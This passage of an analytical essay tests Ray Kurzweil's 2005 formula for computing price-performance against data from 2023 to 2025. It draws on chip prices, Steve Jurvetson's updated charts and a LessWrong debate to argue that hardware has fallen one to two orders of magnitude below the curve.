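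At 130 billion per dollar, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023. The 2005 formula gives 1.07 × 10¹⁶, 83 times as much. The newer Nvidia chip is also below the curve, because the formula gives 2.3 × 10¹⁶ for 2024, 46 times that chip's level. *Halfway to the Singularity* makes the same comparison for 2023 and also finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude.

Inflation accounts for some of the gap. Kurzweil's appendix doesn't state which year's dollars the formula uses. If they are dollars of 2000, then $1,000 in the formula is worth about $1,770 in 2023 money, and the shortfall drops from 83-fold to about 47-fold. Even then, the formula reaches the actual 2023 level before the end of 2017.

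The 2005 book also contained a slower schedule. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expected in the main text that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s, whereas the appendix formula gives late 2025. In the 2024 book he gives the current doubling time as about sixteen months. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ computations per second in about 2031, eight years late, and 10¹⁷ in about 2036, so the slower schedule also looks too fast.

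*Halfway to the Singularity* is much more pessimistic. It predicts that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ in 2045, and possibly as much as 10¹⁹. Reaching 10¹⁹ would require doubling every sixteen months. The lower range seems too low, since it implies doubling only every three and a half to seven years for the next two decades, and doubling every two years would give almost 3 × 10¹⁷. The formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ for 2045.

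Readers of the new book could easily miss the shortfall, because Kurzweil has lowered his estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain. In 2005 he put it at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His 2024 estimate is 10¹⁴, as the blog review *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024) points out. By the new estimate, $1,000 did buy a brain's worth of calculation in 2023, as he had predicted. The lower figure may well be better, and Moravec had used it since the 1990s, but adopting it doesn't bring the price of calculation any closer to the 2005 curve.

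### When the gap opened

Kurzweil's 2024 book contains enough figures to compare the curve with his data at four dates. He writes that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and about 1.6 trillion times as much as in 1959. Dividing the 2023 value by these numbers gives the two middle rows of the table. Each doubling time is an average over the period since the previous row's date.

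| Year | Kurzweil's data, per $1,000 | 2005 formula, per $1,000 | Doubling time, data | Doubling time, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 0.007 | 0.047 | | |
| 1959 | 81 | 22 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 2005 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |

The data lie below the formula in 1939, above it in 1959 and below it again from 2005, so the formula bends more sharply than the data do. The formula's doubling time falls by more than half from the first interval to the last, while the doubling time in the data rises slightly and then falls slightly.

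Most of the shortfall arose after 2005. The formula predicts a 220,000-fold gain between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times the 11,200-fold gain that Kurzweil reports. This comparison doesn't depend on which year's dollars the formula uses, since the same correction applies to both years. The remaining factor of four already existed when the book came out, and inflation could explain almost half of it.

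Each row is based on one record machine, so the doubling times are rough. The drop to 1.3 years after 2005 also partly reflects a change of hardware. The best value in 2005 was an ordinary processor, and in 2023 it was an AI chip, which does a narrower kind of work much more cheaply. Within one kind of chip, progress since 2005 has been slower, as the previous section showed.

### One graphics card, four speeds

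How far today's computers are from Kurzweil's curve depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, is a useful example because it has several official speeds. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, gives the card's price as $1,600, and a reply to the post lists the speeds.

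| Operation | Trillions per second | Per $1,000 | Shortfall from the formula in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 83 | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 208-fold |
| 16-bit, Tensor Cores | 330 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 52-fold |
| 8-bit, Tensor Cores | 661 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26-fold |
| 8-bit, Tensor Cores, skipping zeros | 1,321 | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 13-fold |

The step from 32 to 16 bits raises the count fourfold because it also moves the work to Tensor Cores. The step to 8 bits doubles it. The last doubling applies only to AI models whose numbers include zeros in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip half of the multiplications. Altogether, the count rises sixteenfold, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, on the same card at the same price. On Kurzweil's curve, that increase takes four years, from 2015 to 2019.

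There is a case for using low-precision numbers, since Kurzweil's 2001 note assumed that neural-network operations would be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. An 8-bit multiplication on a Tensor Core is close to what he had in mind. Even on the most generous count, though, the card falls short of the curve by a factor of 13.

The same note can be read in a way that is more favorable to the curve. If the curve includes the full hundredfold discount, its value for ordinary calculations in 2023 is only 1.1 × 10¹⁴, and the card's 32-bit speed comes to half of that, so ordinary calculation would be nearly on schedule. The neural-network operations that the curve is supposed to count would still be late, because this card runs them at most 16 times as fast as 32-bit ones. Applying the note to the 2005 formula is also odd, because Kurzweil left the note out of the book.

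### Chips on sale in 2025

For 2025 the formula gives 5.0 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI priced the H100 at $26,000 that year, and its figures imply roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's newer GB300. The GB300 rows use the speeds of the closely related B300. The TPU v6e price is again Google's own cost. None of the speeds assumes that the chip skips zeros.

| Chip | Precision | Per $1,000 | Shortfall | Year the formula reaches this level |
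|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | 7.6 × 10¹³ | 660-fold | 2016 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 8-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 450-fold | 2016 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 140-fold | 2018 |
| Google TPU v6e | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 110-fold | 2018 |

Converting these figures to 2000 dollars would nearly halve each shortfall, but the best chip in Epoch AI's data would still fall below the curve by a factor of about 60. The RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, does as well at 8 bits as most of these chips. Gaming cards often give more peak speed per dollar than data-centre chips, which have more memory and faster links to other chips. A chart of peak speed alone therefore omits much of what data-centre customers pay for.

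For the curve to be right again in 2030, $1,000 would have to buy 2.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Price-performance would have to double about every five months from the TPU v6e's level in 2025 to reach that.

### How updated charts stay on trend

Jurvetson has updated the chart several times, and the type of chip at the leading edge has changed. In his 2016 version, *Moore’s Law over 120 Years*, the seven latest points were all Nvidia graphics chips, after three decades in which ordinary processors had led. In August 2021 he put the D1 at the top, a chip Tesla had just announced for its Dojo supercomputer. His 2023 version added Nvidia's A100 and H100 and kept Dojo in the lead. In the 2024 version, the top-right point is a chip from a company called Mythic.

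A chart of the best price-performance can legitimately switch to whichever technology leads, and Kurzweil's early machines also came from several technologies. Jurvetson notes that thousands of other machines would lie below his line, including everything Intel had made in the previous fifteen years. But each switch also narrowed the range of work being measured. A mainframe of 1965 could run any program at roughly its stated speed, while the newest points on the chart show the speed of low-precision multiplications for neural networks. Jurvetson describes the H100 as a transitional design, with 8-bit performance optimized for AI.

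The 2016 version of the chart was close to the curve. Jurvetson wrote in a comment that its latest card could do between 11 trillion and 44 trillion integer calculations per second. If the card cost about $1,200, as Nvidia's top consumer card did that year, the higher speed gives 3.7 × 10¹³ calculations per second per $1,000. The formula's value for 2016 is 6.5 × 10¹³, less than twice as much. The lower speed gives about a seventh of the formula's value. If the higher speed is used, the big miss is therefore fairly recent, and someone checking the chart in 2016 had some reason to think the curve was holding.

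The more recent leaders are harder to check because some never had a price. Tesla built the D1 for its own use, and Jurvetson's commentary doesn't explain what price he gave it. He was more open about Google's TPUs. He first left them out because Google shared neither their cost nor their speed per chip. When people on Twitter complained, he added an estimate that assumed 180 trillion operations per second, half the speed of the D1. In January 2022, after obtaining Google's detailed figures, he wrote that he had slightly overestimated the performance per dollar and would lower their dot on the chart once the numbers were public.

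The TPU v5e, which Google leases, poses the same problem in Kurzweil's data. His figure of 130 billion operations per second per dollar implies a price of about $3,000, if he used the chip's 8-bit speed of 393 trillion operations per second. The LessWrong post estimates a price of $4,730 from Google's hourly rental rates, which lowers the figure to 83 billion. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at cost, which it warns overstates their price-performance, and it excludes Dojo from its data.

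The Mythic dot at the end of the line is a prediction of what the company's chip might achieve in 2026 if Mythic moved it from a very old manufacturing process to a newer one, so it isn't evidence that the trend has continued. Jurvetson is an investor in Mythic.

Even real misses are hard to see at this scale. If a chart covering 128 years and 21 orders of magnitude is 20 centimetres wide and 12 centimetres tall, a dot a hundred times too low is 11 millimetres below the curve. But the curve is steep there, so its nearest point is only about 7 millimetres away, and early machines from a single year can be scattered over nearly that distance.

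An error in the 2016 chart shows how easily people overlook misplaced points. A reader pointed out that Kurzweil's last dot, from 2008, appeared at about 2004. Jurvetson first replied that all the historical points lined up, then discovered that he had stretched the image for a slide and its parts had stretched by different amounts. Kurzweil's formula rises about twelvefold in four years around that time, so the error made the machine look about twelve times better than it was.

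Kurzweil's 2024 chart contains a larger deviation. *Will our children become cyborgs?* points out that the line is flat from 1978 to 1988 and took another five or six years to catch up. At the chart's average rate of growth, ten flat years leave computers behind the trend by a factor of almost 90, which is about the size of the miss in 2023. Kurzweil still called the line "absolutely straight" in the Science Friday interview.

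Hardware fell far behind the curve during the flat decade and then recovered, so a defender of the curve could hope for another recovery. This one would have to be much faster, because the formula's yearly growth had reached about 114% by 2023, roughly twice the 56% of a straight line through Kurzweil's data.

### The LessWrong defence

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, the forum post whose forecasts for 2030 came up earlier, set out to explain why published doubling times of two to three years were poor guides to the future. As evidence that Kurzweil's trend had persisted "essentially unabated", it added one new point to his plot, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card. The card performs 21.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second and cost $270, which is about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000.

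That is about 1/135 of the value Kurzweil's formula gives for 2023. The author had fitted a separate curve to the printed plot by eye, and on the plot the card looked close enough. A table the author added later also mixed precisions. It labels the 32-bit speeds of the RX 7600 and the RTX 4090 as 8-bit and compares them with true 8-bit speeds for Google's and Nvidia's AI chips. The reply listing all of the RTX 4090's speeds was a response to this error.

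The post mainly argues that a short record gives too long a doubling time. A study of the last ten or fifteen years covers only one technology, such as the graphics chip, and each technology follows an S-curve that eventually flattens. The next technology then restores the long-term trend. The post adds that anyone who had made ten-year forecasts with a plain exponential in the past century would have been consistently wrong.

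The warning is reasonable for short records, but the long record doesn't support the conclusion. Kurzweil's own data span 84 years and several technologies, and the doubling time averages 1.55 years without steadily declining. The claim about past forecasts is also too strong. In Nordhaus's data, a plain exponential projected from 1975 at the average postwar rate overestimates price-performance in 1985.

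One commenter, an AI researcher and former chip designer, used a Wikipedia list of record machines to argue that progress had slowed. Price-performance improved a hundredfold in the six years from 1997 to 2003. The next hundredfold gain took nine years, and the one after that, which ended with the same RX 7600, took eleven. The doubling time thus rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7. The commenter expected AI to help with chip design by 2030 but bet against superexponential growth over the next decade.

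Another commenter asked what would happen if someone tested the model on past data. The author responded to the comment's point about the thousandfold figure but not to this question, and the thread contains no such test.

The author's best reply was that performance per dollar can rise because chips get cheaper, even if they don't get faster, and that growing demand for AI might bring larger factories and more competition. A commenter pointed to reports that profit made up 80% to 90% of the price of Nvidia's chips. Selling them near cost would raise price-performance to more than 10¹⁵ per $1,000.

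The chip designer answered that this price left out research, testing and packaging. AMD, which made the card in the post, earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023, so it had little room to cut prices. Lower margins could also raise price-performance only once. A tenfold price cut equals 3.3 doublings, and Nvidia's chips would still have been about ten times below the formula in 2023 after such a cut.

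The post's two forecasts for 2030 were a tenfold rise on a plain exponential and about a thousandfold rise on the superexponential curve. Epoch AI's average for AI chips rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. At a constant growth rate over the seven years to 2030, the tenfold forecast implies a 2.5-fold rise by late 2025, and the thousandfold forecast implies a 15-fold rise. Kurzweil's formula, in which the growth rate increases over time, gives about 8-fold.

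The plain exponential has been almost exactly right so far. Epoch AI's average covers what companies bought, while the post was about the best hardware available, which may have improved somewhat more. Price-performance rose about 3.5-fold from the TPU v5e in Kurzweil's data to the TPU v6e in Epoch AI's, though the two prices come from different estimates. The average would have to double every seven months from the end of 2025 to reach a thousandfold gain by the end of 2030, and chip rents have risen since then.

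### Does Kurzweil still claim a double exponential?

In his recent statements, Kurzweil describes ordinary exponential growth. In the introduction to the 2024 book, he calls the trend "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. He told Bessemer that price-performance had increased by the same amount every year for 80 years, and told Science Friday much the same. He spoke of a "smooth, exponential trend" in a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, which LifeArchitect.ai transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*.

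In an email that Washington Monthly (2005) published, Kurzweil distinguished exponential from double-exponential growth by whether the line on a logarithmic plot is straight or curves exponentially. By that definition, his 2024 chart shows a plain exponential. He hasn't withdrawn the earlier claim in any of these statements, and he still says that progress is accelerating, which in everyday speech is true of any exponential.

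Kurzweil's position is now close to the one he held in 1995, when he described an essentially straight line with a doubling time of 18 months. The average doubling time in his new data is 18.6 months, and the reviewer on the blog got 18.4 months by fitting a line to most of the printed points. Kurzweil still sometimes uses faster figures. In Barcelona he said that information technology gets 50% cheaper every year, which would mean a doubling every 12 months.

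Jurvetson continued to describe the trend as a double exponential for longer. In commentary from 2021 and 2023, he wrote that Kurzweil's curve had held for over 120 years, with price-performance doubling every two years and, for the past 35 years, every year. Two constant rates in succession make a piecewise exponential, so his summary fits that shape at least as well as a double exponential. The commentary on his 2024 version doesn't mention a double exponential.

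Starting the chart in 1939 makes it look straighter. Kurzweil explains in a note that he included only programmable computers so that the machines would be comparable. This excludes the hand-operated calculators, whose speeds and prices are the most doubtful, and the decades of slow improvement that give the longer chart much of its bend. He adds that approximate figures for earlier devices show the trend going back at least to the 1880s.

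The same straight line can't extend back that far. If price-performance had always doubled every 1.55 years, $1,000 would have bought about one calculation every 20,000 years fifty years before the Z2, yet a clerk with a pencil could add two numbers in seven seconds. Price-performance must have grown far more slowly before 1939 than afterwards, so the full record bends, but most of the bend comes before the chart of Kurzweil's new data begins.
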